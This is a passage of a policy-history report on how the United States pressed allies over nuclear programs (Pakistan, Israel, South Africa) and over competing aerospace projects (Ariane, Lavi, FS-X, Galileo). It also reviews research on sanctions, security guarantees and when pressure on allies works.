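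Hummel thought only security guarantees against India could persuade Pakistan to give up the program. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid to ease Pakistan's fear of India. Their colleagues rejected the proposal, partly because Congress would not pay for it while Pakistan was plainly building a bomb. Hummel later offered to resume aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale and accepted inspections of its reprocessing work, but the offer led to no agreement.

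By June 1979 the State Department had concluded that it could not reverse Pakistan's enrichment program, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By September officials were discussing a smaller demand, that Pakistan neither test a weapon nor pass the technology on. The United States had therefore begun to retreat before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, though the invasion made the retreat much faster.

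Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration gave him a much larger package, including F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington amendment but insisted that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig wrote that "in all probability" it would.

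### What Zia promised

In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering parts for a bomb. Zia told him that the information must be true, then called it a fabrication in his written reply. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar" without equal.

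When Zia visited Washington that December, Reagan set out four limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a device, pass on the technology, violate international inspections, or reprocess fuel outside them. In 1984 Reagan added that Pakistan should not enrich uranium above 5 percent, far below the level a bomb needs. By June 1986 Pakistan had passed that limit. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wrote that Zia had lied again and would keep lying unless he faced a real choice between aid and enrichment. The administration warned Pakistan instead of forcing that choice.

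In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted to make aid conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House could not honestly have certified that, so it backed a weaker amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler. This required the president to certify only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid reduced the risk of its acquiring one.

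This gave officials a reason not to learn too much, since some feared that Reagan would be unable to certify if the Pakistanis ever told them the truth. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, reports that an arms control official thought the State Department may have influenced the trial of a Pakistani smuggler to protect relations with Pakistan. In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, another Pakistani, for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta, and a court convicted him later that year. Reagan certified again anyway. The National Security Archive, quoted by Pakistan Today (2013), concluded that his White House "used loopholes" to avoid enforcing sanctions.

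Soviet forces left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and most American aid stopped. The United States also held back F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. Washington no longer needed Pakistan for the war, which probably explains the decision better than any change in the bomb program over the previous year.

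### The bargain before and after December 1979

Invented numbers can show how the first section's condition for stopping, B < q × r × L + G, fits Pakistan's decision to continue. In this example, B, the program's value to Pakistan, is 40. By the spring of 1979 Washington had photographs of the plant, so q, the chance of discovery, was 1. The Symington amendment made punishment almost certain, so r, the chance of punishment after discovery, was perhaps 0.9. But Pakistan received little aid, so L, its loss if punished, was only about 10. Congress would not pay for a large offer, so G, the value of the offer, was around 5. The right-hand side was therefore 1 × 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14, well below 40.

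After the invasion Pakistan had much more to lose. Suppose the new aid and aircraft raised L to 60, and r fell to 0.1 because withholding them would now damage Washington's own war effort. G fell to zero because Pakistan received the aid whether or not it stopped enriching uranium. The total was then 0.1 × 60 = 6, less than half the earlier figure, even though the aid at stake was six times as large.

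In April 1980 the CIA reported that Pakistani officials thought Washington had become "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". Zia repeatedly promised not to "embarrass" the American president, which suggests he knew what the administration feared most. Israel also had reason to doubt American threats in 1969, since Johnson had already let the Phantom sale go ahead without the assurances Warnke wanted.

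The same aid could still deter a nuclear test. Everyone would see a test, and Congress had made the aid directly conditional on Pakistan not testing, so r for testing was perhaps 0.8. Shahi had told the Americans that a country benefits from having a nuclear capability rather than from using it, so a test might have added only 5 to what Pakistan already had. The expected loss from testing was 0.8 × 60 = 48, well above that gain, and Pakistan did not test.

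By 1998 Pakistan had much less American aid left to lose. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May, which made a Pakistani test far more valuable in domestic politics and as a warning to India. President Clinton urged restraint and offered to help restore what Pakistan had lost, but Pakistan tested on 28 May.

A firmer threat might not have stopped Pakistan's program in the 1980s. Adelman thought it might, but in 1981 State Department analysts had written that Pakistan would not give up the program, and they had the better evidence. The United States did cut Pakistan off in 1979 and 1990, and Pakistan kept its program both times. Rival priorities explain why Washington gave up trying, but the program may have been worth more to Pakistan than anything Washington could take away. The same may be true of Israel, whose people Kissinger counted among the few "whose survival is genuinely threatened",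 in a memorandum quoted in History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*.

### Was restraint a success?

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building the bomb, contrary to many accounts that it did little to stop friendly states. When it failed, they argue, it tried to prevent further steps such as testing and turning a device into a usable weapon. Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, describes informal deals with all three governments. In one reviewer's summary, Washington turned a "blind eye" as long as they did not test.

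The case of South Africa supports part of this argument. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Under pressure from both superpowers and several European governments, South Africa abandoned the site. It then built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990, more because the Cold War and apartheid were ending than because of foreign pressure.

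Keeping the Israeli and Pakistani bombs quiet was more than an excuse American officials made up after failing to stop the programs. Kissinger wrote his draft before Nixon met Meir, and American officials were discussing a ban on Pakistani testing almost nineteen years before Pakistan tested. Some of them also had good reasons for this aim, since an open Israeli bomb would have put Arab governments under pressure to get their own or to ask Moscow for protection. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholarly reviews, the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear a chain of new nuclear states in a way that Israel's undeclared weapons never did.

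It is harder to say how much of the restraint was due to Washington. Israel had its own reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of provoking its neighbors or the Soviet Union. It has never acknowledged a test, though some experts suspect that an Israeli test caused the flash an American satellite detected over the southern ocean in 1979. Pakistan had less need to test because China had helped with its weapon design. In January 1979 American intelligence expected a Pakistani test by 1983 or 1984. The test came about fourteen years later than expected, and American aid can explain at most the part of the delay before October 1990.

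The other limits on Pakistan failed. Pakistan enriched uranium to weapons grade, and in December 1985 the Pentagon's intelligence agency reported a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October. Khan's network went on to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These sales were probably the most damaging consequence, and they broke a promise Reagan had asked Zia for in person.

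By this report's measure, the United States tolerated Israel's program, and tolerated Pakistan's from 1980 to 1990, after which it pressed Pakistan and failed. By tolerating the programs, it gained a long silence from Israel about its program, which was worth having. From Pakistan it gained a delayed test and help in Afghanistan, though it would probably have paid for that help anyway.

Tolerating Israel's program also set a precedent. Continued aid to Israel had encouraged Park Chung-hee's staff, though the sanctions on Pakistan may have discouraged other governments. In June 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, warned the president that the United States was already open to the charge of having accepted Israel's bomb. A second exception for Pakistan, Smith wrote, "would drain most of the consistency out of your nonproliferation policy". Carter noted that he agreed,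 but seven months later his defense secretary promised in Beijing to set the issue aside.

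## Fighter aircraft, rockets and navigation satellites, 1972 to 2004

Rockets, fighter aircraft and navigation satellites, unlike nuclear weapons, have paying customers, so an ally that built its own could take sales from American companies as well as influence from Washington. This gave the United States another reason to object. It also gave it more to bargain with, because it could offer the ally an American product that did the same job.

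### Symphonie and the conditions on launching it

In the 1960s several European governments tried to build a satellite launcher called Europa. Its first stage was Blue Streak, the canceled British missile, whose cost Britain wanted to share with the other governments. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and needed a rocket to launch them.

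The United States had the rockets and also dominated satellite communications. Most of the business went through Intelsat, an international consortium in which the American company Comsat initially held 61 percent of the shares and an effective veto. A 1965 presidential directive barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries' communications satellite programs. In October 1968 NASA, the American space agency, replied that it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor.

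Over the next four years the Europeans tried to find out what the United States would launch, and the answer kept changing. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote that the United States would launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that blocking a launch would require a two-thirds vote against the satellite. Four months later Johnson wrote that two-thirds had to vote in favor. Intelsat had 77 members, so the number of votes Europe needed doubled from 26 to 52.

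Some of Johnson's colleagues thought the conditions foolish. *Items of Interest* (1971), a memorandum by NASA's deputy head, reports that at a White House meeting in August 1971, two of President Nixon's advisers called a later version a "blatant U.S. veto" and wanted to sell Europe rockets to launch from its own soil. Johnson's letter that September offered such sales, but the United States would still decide for itself whether to help with a communications satellite that Intelsat had not approved and Washington had not supported within Intelsat.

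### An offer that shrank

NASA had already offered Europe an alternative to building a launcher in 1969, when its head, Thomas Paine, invited the Europeans to help develop the space shuttle and other projects that would follow the Apollo moon landings. He had told Nixon that this might persuade them to give up their "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" rocket. Washington wanted them to pay at least 10 percent of the shuttle's expected cost, or $1 billion. They expected to spend about that much on a launcher and could not afford both.

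In June 1972 the White House worsened its offer by ruling out European work on the space tug, a vehicle for moving satellites to higher orbits, and discouraging it on parts of the shuttle itself. This left Europe with a laboratory that the shuttle would carry. Stoessel reported in *Post-Apollo Cooperation with the Europeans*, a State Department memorandum of October 1972, that Britain was losing interest as the work became smaller and less sophisticated. West Germany still wanted to take part, and its officials thought that firmer American promises on launches might convince other governments that they did not need a European rocket. Nixon made a public promise on launches that month but kept the conditions on communications satellites.

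### Did the conditions cause Ariane?

On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved a new launcher, later named Ariane. France would manage the project and asked its partners to pay 40 percent of the cost, according to GPS Daily. In the same bargain, West Germany got the shuttle laboratory, Spacelab, and Britain got a satellite for communicating with ships.

In *The genesis of Ariane 1*, ArianeGroup, which makes the Ariane rockets, credits the program to a "draconian non-compete clause" that the United States attached to launching Symphonie. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, believed that Europe would never have approved Ariane if Washington had sold the two launches without conditions.

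The dates complicate this account. France and West Germany did not sign the Symphonie launch agreement until June 1974, eleven months after the 1973 decision to build Ariane. The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975, and could be used only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. If American conditions influenced the Ariane decision, they were the ones NASA and Johnson had set out earlier.

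France would have wanted a launcher even without the American conditions. Stoessel attributed its position mainly to a desire for independence, and suspected that it also hoped the work would help its next military missiles. European officials, scientists and companies also promoted a joint program for its political and industrial benefits (Venditti 2019). But France could not pay for Ariane alone, and most of its partners were unconvinced. Britain thought American rockets were cheaper, and West Germany had lost interest in a European launcher after Europa's last failure, in November 1971. The American conditions probably mattered most as an argument France could use to persuade these partners. Lebeau may well be right that Ariane would have failed without those conditions, since the governments were still haggling in the last days before the vote.

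The United States had set the conditions partly to protect Intelsat, which awarded most of its contracts to American companies. By the mid-1990s Ariane had taken most of the world's commercial launch business.

### The Lavi

Israel decided in 1979 to develop a fighter called the Lavi ("lion") and planned to build 300. It began as a fairly simple aircraft but became one that people compared to the American F-16. American companies supplied the engine, wings, tail and flight-control computer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calculated in *Foreign Assistance* (1987) that the United States had provided $1.33 billion of the $1.46 billion spent on the Lavi since 1980.

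Washington was divided over the Lavi. George Shultz, the secretary of state, helped Israel get licenses for American technology in 1983, and Congress reserved part of Israel's military aid for the project. The Pentagon had doubts from the start. Dov Zakheim, a deputy under secretary of defense, led a study of the aircraft's cost. According to a summary at the Reagan Library (2024), his team accepted Israel's military need for the Lavi and saw little risk that it would perform badly, but found that Israel had "seriously underestimated" the cost.

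Israel put the production cost at $14.5 million per aircraft, and the Pentagon put it at $22.1 million. GAO found fault with both figures. Israel had left out design changes during production, which American estimates normally include. Correcting for this and other problems raised its figure to nearly $17.4 million. The Pentagon had assumed too many hours of labor and too high a wage, and removing the items GAO questioned lowered its figure to $17.8 million. Together, the corrections reduced the gap between the two estimates from $7.6 million to about $400,000.

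Even the lower estimate exceeded the limit of $550 million a year that Israel's defense minister had set for the Lavi. GAO expected the program to need over $1 billion in 1990 if inflation ran at 6 percent, which would have used more than half of Israel's $1.8 billion in annual American military aid. Israeli officials told GAO they hoped Congress would have more money by then.

In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger withheld funds that Congress had approved for Israel's Lavi fighter and demanded that Israel help study American alternatives. JTA's *The Lavi Is a Target of U.S. Anger* put the withheld funds at $67 million. General Dynamics offered to let Israel build an improved version of its F-16 under license. Israel refused, and the first Lavi flew that December. The Pentagon presented its study of alternatives in January 1987. That July, Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) cited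 an Israeli newspaper report that Washington had offered 120 F-16s and other incentives.

On 30 August the Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11 to cancel the Lavi program. All the votes to cancel came from the Labor Party except that of Moshe Nissim, the Likud finance minister, who said he had no choice because of the economy. One Labor minister abstained, according to JTA's *Cabinet Votes to Scrap Lavi*. Israel asked for $450 million to cover canceled contracts. The United States instead let it spend $400 million of its aid at home, up from $300 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

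Ariel Sharon, a minister who voted against cancellation, said Labor was dancing "to the flute of foreigners". The CIA's *The Impact of Cancelling the Lavi on Israel's Aircraft Industry* (1987) attributed the cancellation to rising costs and projected that the industry would lose more than $200 million a year. American pressure and rising costs are hard to separate as explanations, because Israel could afford the Lavi only as long as the United States paid for it. Israel's finance and defense ministries and many of its officers also thought the aircraft would take money from more important weapons. Because cancellation passed by one vote, it probably required both American pressure and Israeli opposition.

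Fear of competition seems a weaker explanation. FAS reports that Washington worried the Lavi would take export sales from the F-16 and F-18. But the Lavi contained so many American parts that Israel would have needed American permission to sell it abroad, and the Pentagon thought few countries would buy it.

### The FS-X: a joint fighter on paper

Japan paid for its own weapons, so the United States could not stop a Japanese fighter program by withholding aid. But Japan relied on American protection and sold a great deal to American consumers. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history written for the US Air Force, describes how Washington used this dependence, cautiously at first.

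In 1985 Japan was planning the FS-X, its first world-class fighter since the Second World War. The Pentagon wanted an aircraft that worked easily with American forces and did not waste Japan's defense budget. It also wanted to prevent Japan from developing an arms industry that could support a more independent foreign policy. By early 1986 American officials had concluded that Japan would never just buy or copy an existing fighter, and proposed that the two countries modify one together.

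Japanese engineers and air force officers resisted, partly by telling the American companies very little about what the aircraft had to do. But Japan's political leaders were worried about trade disputes and could see what was happening to the Lavi. In July 1986, the month Weinberger blocked the Israeli funds, Japan added joint development to its official options. The next year it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Anger in Washington over the sale made an all-Japanese fighter politically impossible. In October 1987 Yuko Kurihara, the head of Japan's defense agency, agreed to base the FS-X on an American fighter, soon confirmed as the F-16. He made clear he was doing this for the sake of the alliance.

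Under the formal agreement of November 1988, Japan would pay for everything and American companies would get 40 percent of the development budget. Japan would receive technical data on the F-16. In return, Japan would give the United States, free of charge, any technology it derived from that data, and the United States could buy technology Japan had developed alone.

When the agreement reached Congress in early 1989, critics attacked it for giving aerospace technology to America's strongest economic rival. The Defense and State departments had not consulted the Commerce Department while negotiating, as GAO (1989) told Congress. The new Bush administration asked Tokyo for more guarantees, which angered the Japanese. Congress passed a resolution imposing its own conditions, but Bush vetoed it and the program went ahead.

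One limit on technology transfer concerned software. The F-16 is deliberately unstable to make it agile, so a computer has to adjust its control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. Engineers who change the wings or fuselage must also change the computer's program, which requires the source code, the version people can read and edit. The United States would release some source code for the aircraft's other electronics but none for its flight controls, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*.

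Japan wrote its own flight-control software. Its engineers had already flown a test aircraft with computerized controls, but the task was still difficult. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reported that American officials considered this software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, which was by then about two years late. The prototype flew later that year. Withholding the code therefore delayed the flight by two years at most, and probably less, because Japan had also redesigned much of the aircraft. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) reported that the estimated development cost had by then risen about 70 percent from the original $1.1 billion.

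The Japanese engineers had wanted this redesign from the start. They gave the aircraft a new composite wing and a Japanese radar, mission computer and electronic warfare system. General Dynamics raised few objections because it made airframes and had no commercial reason to insist on other American companies' electronics. Pentagon officials assumed that American engineers would have more influence than their Japanese counterparts once work began. Lorell calls the result a "virtually all-new Japanese-developed fighter".

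He blames this largely on divisions in Washington. The Pentagon wanted to give Japan enough F-16 data to make a separate Japanese design unnecessary. Congress and the Commerce Department wanted to hold data back, and Japan had to develop whatever they withheld. The United States did make money from the program. Its companies were due 40 percent of the production work, worth an estimated $4.1 billion, as well as their share of development, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997). But GAO had concluded in 1995 that the FS-X would make Japan less dependent on American suppliers in future, nearly the opposite of what the Pentagon had intended.

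### Galileo: moving the signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the US military, which offers a free civilian signal to anyone. In the late 1990s the European Union began planning its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, under civilian control. According to a paper from the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies, the United States at first questioned whether Europe needed one. Galileo would compete with GPS, and CSIS (2004), a Washington research center, describes the American opposition as strong.

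In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defense ministers with a more specific complaint, that Galileo was going to use some of the same frequencies as the M-code, a new encrypted military signal the United States was planning. American commanders wanted to be able to jam civilian navigation signals that an enemy might use on a battlefield, while their own forces kept using the M-code. If a Galileo signal overlapped the M-code, they could not jam Galileo without also jamming the M-code.

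Both systems transmit around the same central frequency, 1,575.42 megahertz (MHz), but a signal can be designed to put its power close to the center or farther out. The M-code puts most of its power in two bands, about 5 to 15 MHz on either side of the center. The two governments agreed on a design called BOC(1,1) for both systems' civilian signals. It keeps most of its power within about 2 MHz of the center, so a jammer aimed at the middle of the band would leave the M-code largely untouched. Galileo's encrypted service for European governments used a different design, with power centered about 15 MHz out, at the outer edge of the M-code's bands.

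The negotiators agreed on the signals in February 2004, after three years of talks by Times Higher Education's (2004) count, and the two sides signed a full agreement that June. The agreement, published on EUR-Lex, defines Galileo as an "autonomous" European system. The shared civilian signal also helped ordinary users by making it easier to build receivers that used both Galileo and GPS.

Europe may also have received US technology in return. *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007), an article in the aviation trade publication AIN, reported that the United States supplied cesium atomic clocks, whose export it normally controlled very tightly, as part of undisclosed trade-offs behind the agreement. Neither side could pass technology to third parties without permission, and the article suggested that Washington had China and India in mind, since both had invested in Galileo.

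The United States had little power to stop Galileo. Europe was paying for it and had registered a claim to the frequencies, which it had to start using by 2006 or lose. It met the deadline with a test satellite launched from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, in December 2005, according to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*. But Europe's armies relied on GPS and fought alongside American forces, so European governments also had reason to protect the M-code, a military GPS signal. Once Washington asked only for a different Galileo signal, Europe could agree without giving up anything it badly wanted.

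### Buying out a program

| Program | Who paid | What the United States supplied | Substitute on offer | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonie | France and West Germany | The launch | Intelsat's satellites | Two governments | Limited |
| Ariane | France and partners | Little | American launches, with conditions | Ten governments | Tolerated |
| Lavi | United States, over 90% | Engine, wings, flight computer | F-16s | Israel alone | Halted |
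| FS-X | Japan | F-16 data, engine | A modified F-16 | Japan alone | Limited |
| Galileo | European Union and members | Reportedly atomic clocks | Free use of GPS | A bloc | Limited |

The word "tolerated" fits Ariane because by 1973 the United States was no longer trying very hard to prevent it. The space shuttle was supposed to make such rockets obsolete.

The patron had a substitute to offer in every case, but only the Lavi ended. In the first section's terms a substitute is part of G, the value of what the patron offers for stopping. How much it is worth depends on what the ally wanted from its own program. Suppose that the substitute would do the job equally well for as long as the ally has it. The ally should then keep its own program if

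**A + c × V > X**

- A is what the ally gains by making the thing itself, such as skills, jobs and pride.
- c is the chance that the patron will one day cut off the substitute.
- V is what the ally would lose if that happened.
- X is the extra cost of the ally's own program.

European governments once came close to writing down such a calculation. In late 1971 their space research organization decided to prefer European launchers as long as they cost no more than 125 percent of comparable foreign ones. If an American launch cost $20 million, they would pay up to $5 million extra for independence. The limit did not apply if the United States refused a launch. An unconditional American promise to launch European satellites would therefore have kept the limit in force, and a rocket as expensive as Europa might have exceeded it.

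For the Lavi, X was large and easy to see, because Israel could not spend the American aid that went to the plane on anything else. Israel already flew F-16s and depended on American parts with or without the Lavi, so the plane did little to reduce c. That left A, which mattered a great deal to Israel's aircraft industry but much less to its finance minister.

Japan also depended on American parts, but its engineers valued the FS-X mainly for the chance to design a fighter. A finished F-16 would not have given them that, and a joint program satisfied them only because they could turn the F-16 into a different aircraft. GPS was free, so the extra cost of choosing Galileo was the entire cost of the system. Europe paid it partly for the industrial benefits and partly because the expected loss from relying on a service that a foreign military could switch off or jam was high.

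The effect of acting as a bloc is harder to judge because the European programs also had European funding. Japan, which acted alone and paid its own way, got more of what it wanted than Israel did, so money seems to matter even without a bloc. A bloc can also split. In 1972 West German officials told Washington that they would be interested in working with the United States directly if the Europeans could not agree among themselves. The State Department had so far insisted on a broad European group for political reasons. If the department had taken up the German suggestion early, France might have lost its richest partner before the vote on Ariane.

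Having its own rocket did not end Europe's reliance on the United States either. In 2023, with Ariane 6 not yet ready to fly, the European Commission signed a €180 million contract with the American company SpaceX to launch Galileo satellites, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*.

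## What research has found about when pressure works

Nearly all the nuclear cases described so far involve allies that had already started a program, because programs leave records. A government that considered building a bomb but dropped the idea for fear of losing American aid leaves few records. Political scientists have tried to take such governments into account by comparing many countries over several decades.

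### Programs that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting. He credits the laws that Congress began passing in 1976, which made punishment more predictable. He argues that after that, only inward-looking governments with little to lose from American sanctions pursued nuclear weapons.

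Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts 22 cases of sanctions against an ongoing nuclear weapons program. Matthew Fuhrmann points out in his review, published in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, that only 3 succeeded. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 and on North Korea from 2002.

The low rate is partly a selection effect, because the cases researchers can see are not a fair sample. Suppose that 20 states depend heavily on the United States, and that each would start a weapons program if there were no penalty. Congress then passes a law that cuts off aid to any state that starts one. Eighteen states decide that a bomb isn't worth the loss. The other two start programs and continue them even after Washington punishes them. A study of only the sanctions imposed would find two failures and no successes, although the law prevented 18 of the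 20 programs. Fuhrmann compares this to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write, while ignoring the drivers who slowed down.

In the first section's terms, the two states that went ahead valued the program (B) at more than the expected punishment (q × r × L). They had taken sanctions into account when they started, so the sanctions gave them no new reason to stop.

Sanctions can still work on a state that misjudged them. Say a program is worth 35 to a government, discovery is certain, and the government would lose 50 if sanctioned. If it puts the chance of punishment at one in five, it expects to lose 10, so it starts the program. If a new law raises that chance to four in five, the expected loss becomes 40 and the government stops. Miller explains South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both began their programs before the sanctions laws existed. South Korea fits only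 loosely, because it canceled its French reprocessing plant in January 1976, several months before Congress passed the first such law. But Congress was already holding up South Korea's reactor loan, which may have convinced the government that punishment was likely.

The example of the 20 states assumes that all of them wanted a bomb, which is the hardest thing to find out. If only 3 of the 18 had wanted one, the law would have prevented 3 programs instead of 18, but the record of imposed sanctions would look the same. Failed sanctions therefore can't show that the threat of sanctions works. To show that, Miller compares different periods, and compares states that depended on the United States with states that did not.

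Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after that, according to Brown University's mid-2010s profile *Nicholas Miller*. But pressure may not explain the whole drop, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their sales in the mid-1970s. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which states had joined the treaty, but Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty's existence also affected states outside it. The effects of a change in 1970 are hard to separate statistically from those of a change in 1976 because so few programs started in between.

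The comparison between states is better evidence for Miller, because a treaty open to everyone doesn't readily explain why the states that depended on Washington were the ones that held back. Lanoszka objects that other governments may have learned little from the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, because American officials pressed both quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Those governments could still have learned about American policy by reading the laws.

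Dependence can also come from the nuclear industry itself. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with civil nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they tried. Civil reactors provide skills and plutonium, which make a bomb cheaper to build. But they also bring foreign contracts and inspectors, which make a secret program easier to detect, and they give the country more to lose from sanctions. South Korea, for example, depended on American credit for its reactors.

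### Guarantees, warheads and troops

Research on security guarantees has produced less agreement. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea and found that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, tested three kinds of commitment separately. He found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons stationed in a country reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

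Lanoszka puts troops at the center of his theory and cites Reiter in support, which is odd given Reiter's result. The two may be measuring different things. Lanoszka is concerned with whether a government expects troops to be withdrawn, and the number of soldiers in its country is a poor measure of that.

This evidence also has a selection problem. Reiter notes that some threatened states refuse foreign nuclear weapons because they fear being dragged into a war. The states that accept them may be those that already trusted their protector most, and they might have been less interested in a bomb anyway. In a survey experiment in Britain, credible American nuclear guarantees increased support for investing in British nuclear forces because respondents worried about an American war.

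Simple counts are weak evidence that alliances encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. By Lanoszka's figures, five of NATO's fourteen allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. But states in danger are more likely to want both an ally and a bomb, so the alliance doesn't necessarily cause the interest in a bomb. The samples are also so small that one more Warsaw Pact case would have doubled that alliance's rate from 14 to 29 percent.

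The wording of a guarantee may matter as well. In a draft paper, the political scientist Neil Narang found that states without nuclear weapons were less likely to pursue them when their alliances were more precise and institutionalized. These states also spent less on defense, a drawback for a patron that wants its allies to pay more.

Lanoszka concludes from his case studies that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a program than to make it stop. Miller's statistics support a similar conclusion, but the two explain it differently. Miller thinks the states that start despite the threat of sanctions are unusually determined. Lanoszka thinks an ally starts because it has lost confidence in its protector, so threatening to leave confirms its fears. By then, he argues, the patron's best remaining leverage is the ally's economic and technological dependence. A patron could act on both explanations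 by announcing its penalties well in advance, as Miller's implies, and avoiding sudden troop cuts, as Lanoszka's does.

### Threatening to leave, and leaving

If Lanoszka is right, a threat to abandon an ally could make it want nuclear weapons more. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and foreign policy experts from sixteen European NATO countries answered a survey relevant to this claim. About half of them worked or had worked in government. They rated their support for a national nuclear weapon from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), first in general and then after imagining each of several events.

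| Imagined event | Average support | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | |
| Their country decides to double defense spending over five years | 2.06 | 8% |
| The US president will not defend their country unless it spends more on defense | 2.18 | 15% |
| The US president will not defend their country, or is withdrawing all US forces from it | 2.35 | 24% |

The last row combines two scenarios. Respondents heard about a troop withdrawal only if their country hosted at least 100 American troops or was one of the Baltic states.

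An unconditional announcement that the United States would not defend the ally raised support for a national bomb by about 0.45 points. A conditional threat, which gave the ally a way to keep its protection, raised support by about 0.28 points, more than a third less. Most respondents still opposed a national bomb after the unconditional announcement, yet nearly half named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking one.

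The survey shows that pressure on allies has a modest side effect, but it didn't test whether pressure stops nuclear programs, because the president in its scenario was demanding more defense spending. Meeting that demand makes an ally stronger, whereas giving up a bomb leaves it dependent on the president who has just threatened it. The sample was also small, with about seven people per country. Some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage Washington from leaving, although government officials, who had the most reason to exaggerate, reported no more interest than the others.

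### Buying out a program early

A program gets harder to stop as it advances, partly because less of its cost remains. Suppose a finished arsenal would be worth 60 to an ally and building it would cost 40. At the outset the program is worth 20, so an offer worth 25 would persuade the ally to drop it. Once the ally has spent 30, only 10 of the cost remains, so finishing is worth 50 and the same offer fails. By then the program has probably also acquired laboratories and officials who will defend it. Lanoszka argues that Britain's nuclear force, similarly, would have been much harder to shut down in the 1960s than when it was still a plan.

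An early offer to pay allies for stopping gives them a reason to start. The patron could instead reward every ally that never starts, but that is expensive. If 3 allies out of 20 want a bomb, paying each of them 25 to stop costs 75, while paying all 20 the same amount costs 500. Guarantees and civil nuclear cooperation work somewhat like rewarding every ally, but the patron often provides them for other reasons, so the extra cost is much smaller.

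Miller's book argues that inducements work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, another of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, doubts this in theory, since a reward for stopping and a punishment for continuing should have the same effect if they are equally large and certain. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both governments expected to get the benefits whether they stopped or not. Pakistan certainly did get them without stopping after 1979. Coe's argument does not settle whether a reward that really depends on stopping would work, and there are few cases to test it on.

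### Pairing threats with assurance

Julia Macdonald, also writing in the roundtable, suggests that Taiwan may have believed American threats in the 1970s but continued its program because it expected Washington to abandon it either way. That possibility weakens any study that treats an ally's defiance as proof that the threat wasn't credible.

The American record with adversaries will not have reassured states under pressure to give up a program. CNAS (2019), a Washington research group, points out that Iraq remained under heavy sanctions after dismantling its weapons programs, and that the United States later invaded it. The United States also abandoned the agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium program for eight years, though North Korea had started a secret enrichment program in the meantime.

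In the NATO survey, threatening to end an ally's protection did less damage when the ally still had a way to keep it than announcing that the protection was over. The case for combining threats with assurance is therefore good, though it rests mostly on logic and a few historical cases. A patron can avoid much of the double credibility problem described in the first section by threatening trade, fuel or loans and leaving its military guarantee alone, because the ally can then believe the threat without doubting the guarantee.

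### How to count thirty programs

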